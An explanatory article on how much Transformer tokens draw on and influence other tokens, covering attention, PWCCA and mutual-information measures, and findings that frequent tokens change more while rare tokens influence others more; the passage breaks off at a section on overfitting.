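# How much each token draws on other tokens in a Transformer, and how this varies with word frequency

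## What does it mean for one token to draw on another?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of small units called tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. For each token, the network holds a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation, or hidden state. Each layer revises the vector partly by adding information from other tokens in the same text. This is called context mixing, and it gives "bank" different representations in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

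Tokens differ in how much information they take from other tokens and how much they pass on. Since 2019, several groups have measured both and asked whether very common words, such as "the", differ from rare ones, such as an unusual surname. Their answers vary with the model, its training task and the measurement method.

### Tokens and their starting vectors

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Early neural translation systems used a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not translate or generate a word outside it. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) avoided this problem in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* by adapting a compression algorithm, byte pair encoding, to split words. The algorithm starts from single characters, finds the pair of adjacent units that occurs most often in a large text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until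 the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. These pieces can be common even when the word is rare. For example, the surname "Featherstonehaugh" might be split into "feather", "stone", "ha" and "ugh", each of which is far more common than the name itself.

The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. The original Transformer used 512 numbers per token and added a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The embedding of "the" is the same in every sentence. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) states that the initial embedding "carries no context information on its own". The layers have to add any information about the surrounding text.

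### One token through one layer

A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Write $x_i$ for the representation of token $i$ as it enters the layer, in a text of $n$ tokens. Attention begins by multiplying every representation by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The results are the query, the key and the value. (Some models also add a constant vector at each of these steps.) Queries and keys serve only for matching. The dot product of the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ gives a score, which is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The model divides each score by the square root of $d_h$, the length of the query vector, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

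$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i k_j^\top / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i k_m^\top / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The number $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ places on token $j$. The weights that a token places are positive and add up to 1. A token can also attend to itself, so it usually places some of the weight there.

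The values carry the content. The model multiplies each value by its attention weight, adds the products together, and passes the sum through a fourth learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$. It does all this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads with their own matrices. The original Transformer had eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. In the notation of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, lightly simplified, the combined output of $H$ heads is

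$$\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Two more steps complete the attention block. The residual connection adds the original $x_i$, unchanged, to the output of the heads. Layer normalisation (LN) then subtracts the mean of the resulting numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\left(\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i) + x_i\right)$$

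A token therefore contributes to its own new representation through both the residual connection and its attention weight on itself, $\alpha_{i,i}$. The context contributes only through the terms of the sum where $j \neq i$. A token with almost all its attention weight on other tokens may still change little if the heads' output vector is small compared with $x_i$.

The feed-forward block multiplies $\tilde{x}_i$ by one learned matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. In the original model, the first matrix widened the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and the second narrowed it back to 512. A further residual connection and normalisation follow, and the result goes to the next layer. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), current designs consistently normalise before each block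 instead of after it, and many use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that does not subtract the mean. In these designs, the running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream.

Of these steps, only attention moves information between positions. The matrix products that make queries, keys and values use one position's vector at a time, as do the residual connection and the normalisation. Vaswani and colleagues describe the feed-forward block as acting on "each position separately and identically". Recent hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence but by a different mechanism.

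*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing which inputs to a language model reach its output, describes two ways a small change at token $j$ can affect what one head delivers to token $i$. The change can alter token $j$'s value, which is the content the head takes from that token. It can also alter token $j$'s key, which shifts the head's attention between token $j$ and the other tokens. This shift has no effect if token $j$'s value already equals the weighted average that the head delivers. Both effects are proportional to the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$, so if that weight is zero, a small change at token $j$ doesn't affect what the head delivers to token $i$.

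Attention weights do not directly measure influence. Xu and colleagues proved that a head can place heavy weight on a piece of text that does not affect the output, and that text with only faint weight can still determine the output.

A token can also draw on another indirectly, through earlier layers. In the sentence "Ibsen burned the letter", the representation of "letter" may contain some information from "Ibsen" after one layer. A token that attends to "letter" in the next layer picks up some of that information, even if it places no weight on "Ibsen". So the amount that one layer adds from each position doesn't measure how much each input word has shaped a representation by layer 20.

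### Which positions a token can draw on

The training task determines where a token's context lies. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compares three tasks. Most of the evidence on word frequency comes from models trained on one of them.

| Task | What the model learns to predict | Positions a token can draw on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine translation (MT) | The sentence in another language | The whole source sentence |
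| Language modelling (LM) | The next token | Itself and earlier tokens |
| Masked language modelling (MLM) | The original token at selected positions | The whole text, some of it hidden or altered |

In a translation Transformer, the encoder turns the source sentence into representations, and the decoder draws on them to produce the translation one token at a time. Voita and colleagues studied the encoder, where every position can attend to every other. The decoder can draw on all of the encoder's representations, so no single one has to yield a prediction of its own.

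A language model predicts each token from those before it. If a position could attend to later tokens, it would have access to the token it is supposed to predict, so the model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. GPT and most chatbots are based on this design. The representation at "Ibsen" is used to predict the next word, so it can contain nothing from "letter", which comes later.

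Masked language modelling goes back to *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a model built so that each token could use context on both sides. The training procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random and trains the model to restore them. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the mask token never appears in ordinary use, so a model trained only on masks would then face unfamiliar input. The model doesn't predict the unselected 85%, but their representations still supply context for predicting the selected tokens.

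According to Voita and colleagues, each representation helps to predict an output and also preserves information that the model uses to build the representations of other tokens.

### Received and sent influence

A token's received influence is how much the other tokens in a text shape its representation. Its sent influence is how much it shapes theirs. Suppose a translation encoder processes "Ibsen burned the letter", with each word as one token, and one head produces the attention weights below. The numbers are invented, and attention weight stands in for influence only to keep the arithmetic simple. Each row shows where one token's new information comes from.

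| | from "Ibsen" | from "burned" | from "the" | from "letter" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| to "Ibsen" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| to "burned" | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| to "the" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| to "letter" | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

A token's received influence is the sum of the weights in its row, excluding the weight on itself. This is 0.90 for "the" and only 0.20 for "Ibsen". A token's sent influence is the sum of the weights in its column, with the same exclusion. "Ibsen" sends 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.35 = 1.10 to the other tokens, and "the" sends 0.12. So "the" receives more influence than "Ibsen" but sends less.

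The arithmetic doesn't force this pattern. Each row must add up to 1, but a column can add up to almost anything between zero and the number of tokens. If "the" had placed 0.95 of its weight on itself, its received influence would drop to 0.05 while its sent influence stayed at 0.12, both low. A pronoun might be high on both if it receives the identity of the person it refers to and sends it to a later verb. We therefore can't infer how much influence frequent words send from how much they receive.

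A word's position also matters. In a left-to-right language model, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first token has no others to draw on and no other token can draw on the last. "The" comes before its noun in English, so it can't draw on that noun in such a model, though it can in an encoder.

Intuition gives some reason to expect the pattern in the table. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast "Newton", which identifies a particular person without help from the sentence, with "he", which means little until the context supplies a referent. They suggest that words carrying much information of their own act as sources, while words carrying little absorb it from around them. However, a rare surname split into four tokens may need a good deal of mixing before any of them represents a person, and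 that mixing also counts as received influence, which makes the intuition less secure. Cho and colleagues also point out that the flow depends on the pair of words, and they expect "Newton" to pass more to "he" than to "she".

### Frequent and rare words

Word frequencies are extremely uneven. According to *Zipf's law*, a word's frequency is roughly a constant divided by its rank in a list ordered from most to least frequent. The word at rank 2 should occur about half as often as the word at rank 1, and the word at rank 100 about a hundredth as often. In the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words of American English, "the" ranks first with 69,971 occurrences and "of" second with 36,411. Real texts depart from the law at both ends of the list, but their word frequencies are always skewed. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* cites an estimate that 0.3% of distinct English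 words account for half of all the words in running text.

More frequent words have lower rank numbers, so a negative correlation between frequency rank and received influence means that frequent words tend to receive more influence. Ranks depend on the text and the counting method. "And" is third in the Brown Corpus but sixth in the list that Kobayashi and colleagues made by reconstructing BERT's training data.

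Most of the words at the top of such lists are function words, such as articles, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. These express grammatical relations more than they name or describe anything. According to the article *Vocabulary*, the 100 most frequent words in the spoken part of the British National Corpus make up 58.6% of everything said, and only 22 of them are content words. Half of those 22 are prepositions, which many grammars class as function words, so the usual count of content words would be even lower.

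Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, traces this to the sizes of the word classes. Sentences need articles and nouns at broadly comparable rates, but a language has only a handful of articles and tens of thousands of nouns. In a corpus of spoken Dutch, 5 articles make up about 6% of the words, while 91,762 nouns make up about 13%, so the average article is about 8,400 times as frequent as the average noun. Lestrade argues that frequency within a class depends on meaning, so "thing" is more frequent than "submarine" because it applies to more objects. Greek shows the same imbalance between classes. In the educational texts behind the word database *HelexKids 2.0*, nouns, verbs and adjectives make up nearly 78% of the distinct words but under 44% of the running text.

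Comparing frequent words with rare ones thus largely means comparing function words with content words, so a difference between the groups could come from grammar or meaning as easily as from frequency. The border between function and content words is also not firm. The article *Time for a Change* argues that psychologists of language should give up the distinction, partly because it assumes two fundamentally different kinds of meaning, an assumption that leading linguists of rival schools reject. Frequency has the advantage that anyone with the text can count it.

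### Four ways to measure influence

Researchers have four main ways of putting a number on influence, and the numbers need not agree.

- They can compare the representations of a group of tokens before and after a layer, as Voita and colleagues did with a similarity score called PWCCA, and treat a large difference as a sign that the tokens took in much.
- They can split the output of an attention block into the part that came from the token itself and the part that came from its context, which gives the mixing ratio of Kobayashi and colleagues.
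- They can remove a token, or forbid the others to attend to it, and record how far the other representations or the model's predictions move.
- They can take derivatives, which tell how strongly a very small change in one token's vector would alter another's; a full table of these derivatives is a Jacobian.

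## How can influence be measured by comparing representations?

If a layer adds much context to a token's representation, that representation should look different afterwards. Voita and colleagues therefore compared the representations of many tokens before and after a layer. They used a statistical technique that finds matching patterns in two sets of vectors, even if the patterns are in different positions. Subtracting one vector from the other would be the simplest comparison, but it would also register changes that add no information. For example, if a layer reversed the order of the numbers in every vector, the differences would be large even though each vector held the same information as before.

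### From two sets of vectors to one score

The technique is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936. It takes two tables of measurements on the same items. Here the items are occurrences of tokens in their sentences. Table $X$ holds their representations at one layer and table $Y$ their representations at another, with one row per token and one column per number in the vector. After subtracting each column's mean, CCA finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that rise and fall together across the tokens as closely as possible:

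$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\ Ys)$$

The vectors $w$ and $s$ hold the weights, and $\rho_1$ is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds a second pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the first sum from its own table, and so on. Comparing two layers that each have 512 numbers per token gives 512 correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order.

An invented example with four tokens and two numbers per token shows how this works.

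| Token | Earlier layer, $X$ | Later layer, $Y$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Ibsen" | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| "burned" | −3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| "the" | 3, −1 | 0, 2 |
| "letter" | −3, −1 | 0, −2 |

At the later layer, the four tokens' pairs of numbers add up to 2, −2, 2 and −2. These sums are two thirds of the first column of $X$, so the first canonical correlation is 1. That leaves the second column of $X$ (1, 1, −1, −1) and the difference between the two columns of $Y$ (2, −2, −2, 2). These are uncorrelated, so the second canonical correlation is 0. The later layer therefore contains one of the two patterns in $X$ and a new pattern in place of the other.

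*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) reduced such a list of correlations to a single score. It kept only the directions in which the representations vary most, enough to account for 99% of the variance, then applied CCA to them and averaged the resulting correlations. In the example, this keeps both patterns, so the score is 0.5.

A plain average treats every direction as equally important, and networks don't use them equally. In an image classifier, Raghu and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 numbers of a layer. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, therefore replaced the average with a weighted one. This is projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA:

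$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i,\, x_j\rangle\right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found in $X$, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large when $h_i$ accounts for much of what the columns contain. The PWCCA distance is one minus the score.

In the example, the surviving pattern scaled to length 1 is (½, −½, ½, −½). Its dot products with the two columns of $X$ are 6 and 0, so its weight is 6. The lost pattern's dot products are 0 and 2, so its weight is 2. The score is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 0.75, and the distance is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

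*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that squaring the dot products and the correlations in the PWCCA formula gives the share of the variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ can explain, which is 90% in the example. So the PWCCA distance is roughly the part of the earlier representation that no linear formula can recover from the later one.

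The distance depends on the order of the layers because the weights come only from $X$. If the later layer supplies the weights, both patterns in the example count equally and the distance rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Half of the variation at the later layer is new, so 0.25 understates how much was added. Morcos and colleagues call the measure a pseudo-distance because it is asymmetric.

The comparison also needs far more tokens than there are numbers in each vector, because with few tokens CCA can nearly always find sums that match by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that chance inflates similarity scores more as the ratio of vector length to number of samples grows. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle the rows of one table, which breaks any real match, and recompute the score. They then count only the part of the original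 score that exceeds a threshold set by the shuffled scores. Voita and colleagues used more than 100,000 tokens for vectors of 512 numbers. Two unrelated sets of that size would have canonical correlations of roughly 0.07, so chance probably added little to their scores. Chance would matter more for a small group of rare tokens, because inflated similarity would make their vectors seem to change less than they did.

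### Amount of change and influence by masking

To measure the amount of change, Voita and colleagues choose a group of tokens, such as all tokens in a certain frequency range. They run the complete sentences through the model and collect the group's representations at two adjacent layers, $l$ and $l+1$. The amount of change is the PWCCA distance between the two sets. They interpret this distance as the amount of information the tokens receive in that layer, which makes it a measure of received influence. It gives one number per group and layer and doesn't show which other tokens supplied the information.

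Their measure of sent influence, which they simply call influence, involves an intervention:

1. They encode a sentence as usual and save the representations of every token except the chosen one after layer $l$.
2. They encode the sentence again, leaving the first $l-1$ layers as they were. At layer $l$, they forbid the other tokens to attend to the chosen token.
3. They save the other tokens' representations again and compute the PWCCA distance between the two versions.

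A large distance means that the other tokens' representations depended heavily on the chosen token at that layer. The procedure doesn't change earlier layers, so both versions still contain any information that other tokens received from the chosen token before layer $l$. A token that passed on most of its information at layer 1 can therefore have little influence at layer 4, even if representations throughout the sentence contain that information by then.

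Masking a token also increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens, because the weights must add up to 1. Suppose "burned" places weights of 0.45 on "Ibsen", 0.35 on itself, 0.05 on "the" and 0.15 on "letter". With "Ibsen" masked, the other three weights become 0.64, 0.09 and 0.27. The measured distance therefore reflects both the missing content of "Ibsen" and the extra content from the other three. A later method, value zeroing, avoids this by keeping the weights and removing only the chosen token's content.

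### The three models

Voita and colleagues trained models for machine translation (MT), language modelling (LM) and masked language modelling (MLM) on the same data, with the same architecture and starting parameters, so differences between the models should come from the training task. They used the base configuration of the original Transformer, with six layers and 512 numbers per token, and a shared vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The LM and MLM models were the same size as the translation encoder and read only the English side of the data.

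The main experiments used 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs from WMT, a yearly machine translation evaluation. The team repeated them on English–French data, setting aside 2.8 million pairs for analysis and training on up to 38 million others. They also varied the amount of data and the random starting parameters, and they report that their findings held in every case. The MLM model trained for a million steps, because earlier work had found that this task needs long training, while the other two models trained until they converged.

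### How much of a token's identity remains at each layer

Before turning to PWCCA, the team asked how much a representation reveals about the token at its own position. They used mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a token $T$ and some label $C$ it is

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,\,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

This formula needs discrete categories, but a representation is a list of 512 continuous numbers. Earlier studies had divided each neuron's output into bins, which works for layers of a dozen neurons but not for 512. Voita and colleagues instead took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped their representations at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and used each representation's cluster as its category.

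If the text contained only "is", "are", "was" and "were", all equally often, the uncertainty about a token would be 2 bits. If every cluster held occurrences of only one word, knowing a token's cluster would remove all 2 bits. If "is" always shared its clusters evenly with "was", and "are" with "were", it would remove only 1 bit.

In the LM, information about the current token fell from the bottom layer to the top. It fell much less sharply in the MT encoder, which makes sense because the decoder needs to know which words to translate. In the MLM, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The researchers call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

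They then measured information about the token each model had to predict. For LM, this is the next token. For MLM, they used only positions where a random token had replaced the original, so that the input and target differed. In both models, information about the input token fell while information about the target rose. The MT encoder doesn't predict tokens directly, so it has no comparable target.

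A separate test gave similar curves for token identity. The team drew 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. They added 9,000 occurrences of words with similar embeddings, then counted how many of each representation's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. They used the same approach to test what the representations held about surrounding tokens. In the LM model, representations reflected the previous token's identity less towards the top layers, while information about the next token built up. In the MLM model, they reflected the identity of surrounding tokens most at the second layer and less after that.

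*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) finds a related pattern in more recent models. It estimates how much of the information in a model's representations comes from the current token and how much the preceding tokens add. Across 47 models, the better-performing ones tended to have representations with less information about the current token and more about the local context.

Estimates of mutual information can fall even when a layer has lost no information about the input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many networks without internal randomness, the true mutual information between a discrete input and a layer stays constant, because even small differences between vectors preserve all the information about the input. The paper shows that estimates based on bins measure how tightly the representations cluster.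 The same reasoning applies to estimates based on clusters. A review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), extends the point to other common estimators.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for left-to-right Transformers. For almost all parameter settings, two different texts never produce the same final representation. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the hidden states of one layer. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover the 2019 models, whose activation functions set negative numbers to zero. Still, the safest interpretation of the falling curves is that the representations of different words move closer together, not that they lose the information about which word was the input.

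This also affects the recovery in the MLM model. Voita and colleagues suggest that the extra information about the token comes from its context. That is plausible for a masked position, but they measured the recovery on unmasked text, where the token itself was available throughout. The top layers could have made representations easier to distinguish after the middle layers had made them more similar, without new information from other tokens. The results also cover only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, so they can't show whether rare tokens keep more of their identity.

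### Change from layer to layer

Voita and colleagues considered mutual information hard to estimate from samples, so they checked their results with PWCCA. They first compared whole models, using all the tokens in 5,000 sentences. Models trained on different tasks differed far more than models trained on the same task from different starting parameters, so the randomness of training alone doesn't explain the differences between tasks. MT and MLM representations were closer to each other than to LM representations. In both MT and MLM, a token can draw on the whole sentence, and its representation has to stay useful for the word at its own position.

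The distances between adjacent layers fit the mutual-information results. In the MT encoder, the change between layers shrank steadily from bottom to top. The LM and MLM models did not show this pattern. The researchers attribute this to the need to discard information about the input and form a prediction, which causes large changes at later layers. If they're right, much of the change in those layers has little to do with taking in context.

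### Linear changes and feed-forward changes

The PWCCA distance is zero whenever one set of representations is an invertible linear transformation of the other. A layer could rotate all the vectors, or double some of their numbers and halve others, and every canonical correlation would still be 1. (Stretching $X$ can still affect the score in general, because it alters the weights.) PWCCA is therefore useful for comparing separate models or languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) uses it because each language might apply its own linear transformation to a shared space.

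The same property can hide real differences within one model. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the scale of directions matters because it is consistent across networks and affects how they learn. They tested several similarity scores on ten English–German Transformer encoders by checking whether each sublayer's closest match in another encoder was the corresponding sublayer. PWCCA succeeded 87% to 96% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer they took the representation. That result is reassuring for a study of translation encoders, but CCA missed a consistent difference in scale between attention and feed-forward sublayers that another score detected.

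Subtracting the column means also hides any influence that is the same for every token in a group. If every token took in the same vector from the full stop at the end of its sentence, the distance would not reflect this. The distance depends on the variation within the group, which in turn depends on the words in it. A group made up only of "the" starts from identical embeddings, so its representations vary only with position and context. In a group of many different rare words, much of the variation comes from the words themselves, and the residual connection carries it to higher layers. Two such groups could therefore show different amounts of change even if their tokens took in equal amounts of context.

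The amount of change is also measured across the whole layer, including the feed-forward block, which can't bring in anything from other tokens but is nonlinear and can therefore increase the PWCCA distance. *Neurons in LLMs* (Voita, 2023) reports that in OPT language models of up to 66 billion parameters, some feed-forward neurons respond to particular tokens or short sequences and explicitly remove information about the current token. These neurons change a representation without adding anything from other tokens. The amount of change is therefore an indirect measure of received influence, and it is least reliable in layers where the model is mainly preparing a prediction.

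Measuring influence by masking avoids this problem. Both versions of the sentence pass through the same feed-forward block with the same parameters, so any difference between them must begin with the attention that the researchers blocked. The 2019 evidence on how much a token influences others is therefore more direct than the evidence on how much others influence it.

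## What did this show about frequent and rare words in translation and language models?

In the translation and language models, frequent tokens changed more from layer to layer than rare ones and had less influence on the tokens around them. The masked language model did not follow this pattern in some layers. Voita and colleagues grouped tokens by frequency, then measured change by the PWCCA distance between adjacent layers and influence by how much masking a token affected the others.

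| Training task | Amount of change | Influence on other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT | Higher for frequent tokens in every layer | Generally higher for rare tokens, and extreme in the first layer |
| LM | Higher for frequent tokens in every layer, but the gap fades towards the top | Extreme for rare tokens in every layer |
| MLM | Higher for rare tokens when the model restores token identity | Generally higher for rare tokens, but not in the lower layers |

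The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't quantify the gaps, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its size.

The vocabulary also limits how rare a token can be, so the results apply directly to rare tokens but only indirectly to rare words. A surname like "Featherstonehaugh" might be split into common pieces and add nothing to the rare group, which would consist mostly of moderately uncommon words and odd fragments.

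### Why frequent tokens might change more

For the translation encoder, the result fits the intuition that "the" means little alone and takes most of its content from its neighbours. The LM result is less obvious, because there "the" can't draw on the noun that follows it. One possible explanation is that almost any noun or adjective can follow "the", so the model has to use the earlier text to narrow down the next word. "Burkina" nearly always precedes "Faso", so the model needs little else to predict it. Voita and colleagues did not test this idea. They speculate that the gap fades because the upper layers of the LM focus on predicting the next token and do less to take in earlier ones, so the current token's frequency matters less.

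For the masked language model, the researchers conclude that restoring token identity in the upper layers apparently requires more change for rare tokens. The feed-forward block could make part of this change without information from other tokens, so rare tokens don't necessarily take in more context at that stage.

The team repeated both measurements with tokens grouped by part of speech, using an automatic tagger. Parts of speech with many frequent tokens, such as prepositions and conjunctions, generally changed more and influenced others less. This agrees with the frequency results but adds little independent support, because the frequent group and the prepositions and conjunctions are largely the same words. Separating the effects of frequency and grammar would require comparing frequent and rare words within one part of speech, such as the nouns "thing" and "submarine", which the paper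 doesn't do.

### Few common words, many rare ones

A group of frequent tokens contains a few words repeated many times, while a group of rare tokens contains many different words. This alone could produce part of the difference in the amount of change.

Take one direction in which the representations vary, and let $V$ be a group's variance in that direction before the layer. Suppose the layer adds new context information with a variance of 1, unrelated to what was there before. The correlation between the old and new values is then

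$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+1}}$$

In a hypothetical example, all the variation in the frequent group comes from position and earlier context, with $V = 1$. In the rare group, differences between the words themselves add another 8, so $V = 9$. The correlations are 0.71 and 0.95, and if every direction behaves this way, the PWCCA distances are 0.29 and 0.05. The distance for the frequent group is nearly six times as large, even though both groups took in the same amount of new information.

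These numbers are invented, but real embeddings have the same property. After PWCCA subtracts the mean, the embeddings of ten words can vary in at most nine directions. So in a group of the ten most frequent tokens, all the variation in the other 503 directions comes from position when the group enters the first layer. A group of several thousand words can vary in all 512 directions because of the words alone. PWCCA reduces this effect by giving more weight to directions with a lot of variation, which are likely to include the nine that separate the words.

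The same reasoning predicts some of the differences between tasks. In the LM, representations carry less information about the current token in higher layers, so differences between words should contribute less to the variation in the rare group and the gap should fade, as it did. The gap persisted in the MT encoder, which preserves more of each token's identity. The reversal in the MLM model is harder to explain this way, and it shows that PWCCA doesn't automatically give frequent tokens the higher score. However, a group with many different words also has more identity to restore, so the mix of words could have contributed to the reversal.

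Voita and colleagues report no control for the number of distinct words in a group. They could have controlled for it by drawing the same number of words from each frequency range, with the same number of occurrences of each word. They used a sample of this kind in their nearest-neighbour test of token identity. Without such a control, the finding that frequent tokens change more is only weak evidence that they take in more context. The part-of-speech results have the same problem, because English has few prepositions and many nouns.

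### Rare tokens influence others more

This objection applies less to the results on influence. To measure a token's influence, the researchers compare the representations of the other tokens in the sentence with and without the mask, and those other tokens are a mixture of common and uncommon words whichever token is masked. However, a sentence may contain "the" three times, and when the researchers mask one occurrence, the other two can still supply much the same information. The influence of a single "the" may therefore be small even if the sentence's representations depend a good deal on the word.

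Conti, Astruc and colleagues later found a related effect that is consistent with this. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), they reported that minimal changes to rare tokens usually led to larger shifts in the embedding space. These shifts are close to a measure of the influence a token sends to others, though they may also include the change at the altered token's own position.

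### The rare-word head

Voita, Talbot and colleagues had already found part of the mechanism in translation encoders. Their 2019 paper, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, describes an attention head in the first encoder layer that tends to attend to the rarest tokens in a sentence. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT for each language. They trained another English–Russian model on 6 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. Each encoder had six layers with eight heads each.

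Layer-wise relevance propagation showed which heads mattered. It starts from the score of the token that the model ranks highest as the next word of the translation, then works backwards through the network, dividing that score among the neurons at each step in proportion to their contributions. A head's relevance is the total for its neurons as a share of its layer, averaged over many predictions. In all four models, one head in the first layer was far more relevant than the other seven. Because relevance is a share within a layer, this doesn't show how the head compares with heads in other layers.

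The researchers then checked which token received this head's largest attention weight, counting only sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent. In the OpenSubtitles model, it was the rarest token in 66% of these sentences and one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it was one of the two rarest in more than 50%.

The lower figure for WMT is partly due to sentence length. WMT sentences average 24 tokens and subtitles only 8, so a random choice would land on one of the two rarest tokens about 8% of the time in WMT and 25% in the subtitles. Relative to chance, the preference for rare tokens is at least as strong in the WMT models as in the subtitle models. The paper doesn't compare the head with a stricter baseline that favors nouns, verbs and adjectives. The rarest token in a sentence is usually one of these, so the head may be responding to content words or informative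 words rather than to frequency itself.

Heads with high relevance usually place most of their weight on a single token. For example, heads that attend to the previous or next token have an average maximum weight above 0.8. This head, the most relevant in the first layer, was the one clear exception. Its average maximum weight was low, so although its largest weight tends to fall on a rare token, it also draws on other tokens.

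This would suit a head that gives every position a rough indication of the sentence's topic. The blog post *MT Weekly Analyzing Self Attention* (2019) similarly suggests that rare words may attract attention because they tend to reveal the topic. For example, "sonata" could help the encoder interpret "key", "movement" and "played" in the same sentence. If so, attending to rare tokens would be a sensible way to use context.

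### What happened when the researchers removed heads

Relevance scores are indirect, so Voita, Talbot and colleagues also removed heads to see which ones the model could do without. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate, $g_i$, where 1 keeps the head and 0 removes it. Starting from a fully trained model, they continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \left(1 - P(g_i = 0)\right)$$

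The first term is the ordinary translation loss. The second is the expected number of heads that remain, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more of them. During training, the gates are random variables, so the probability that each one is zero can change gradually. Nearly every gate ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed. The researchers kept the decoder's parameters fixed so that the decoder couldn't compensate for the missing encoder heads.

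Most heads could be removed with little loss in translation quality, as measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human reference. The English–Russian WMT model lost only 0.15 points with 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, and the OpenSubtitles model lost 0.25 points with 4 left. When the OpenSubtitles model still had 17 heads, they included a rare-word head and heads for all the other functions the researchers had identified.

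This supports the view that the rare-word head is useful, but the evidence is stronger for other types of head. When the researchers summarize which heads the procedure removes last, they name only those that attend to neighbouring tokens and those that follow grammatical relations. The procedure also keeps training the encoder, so functions can move between heads. For instance, some heads that had attended to neighbouring tokens also began to track grammatical relations.

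Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, found a similar head in a single model trained to translate between English and each of German, French and Romanian. It was again in the first encoder layer. Its largest weight fell on one of the two rarest words in 19% to 36% of cases, depending on the translation direction, with the lowest figure for Romanian to English. Every decoder head did this less than 10% of the time, whether it attended to the translation so far or to the source sentence. Removing about two thirds of all heads lowered BLEU by 0.28 on average, and the rare-word head was among those that remained. Its preference for rare words was weaker than in the 2019 models.

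### Is the extreme influence a result of overfitting?

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. Rare tokens make this easy. If "sonata" occurs in only a few training sentences, the model can use that word to recognise those sentences and reproduce what followed, without learning much from the other words.

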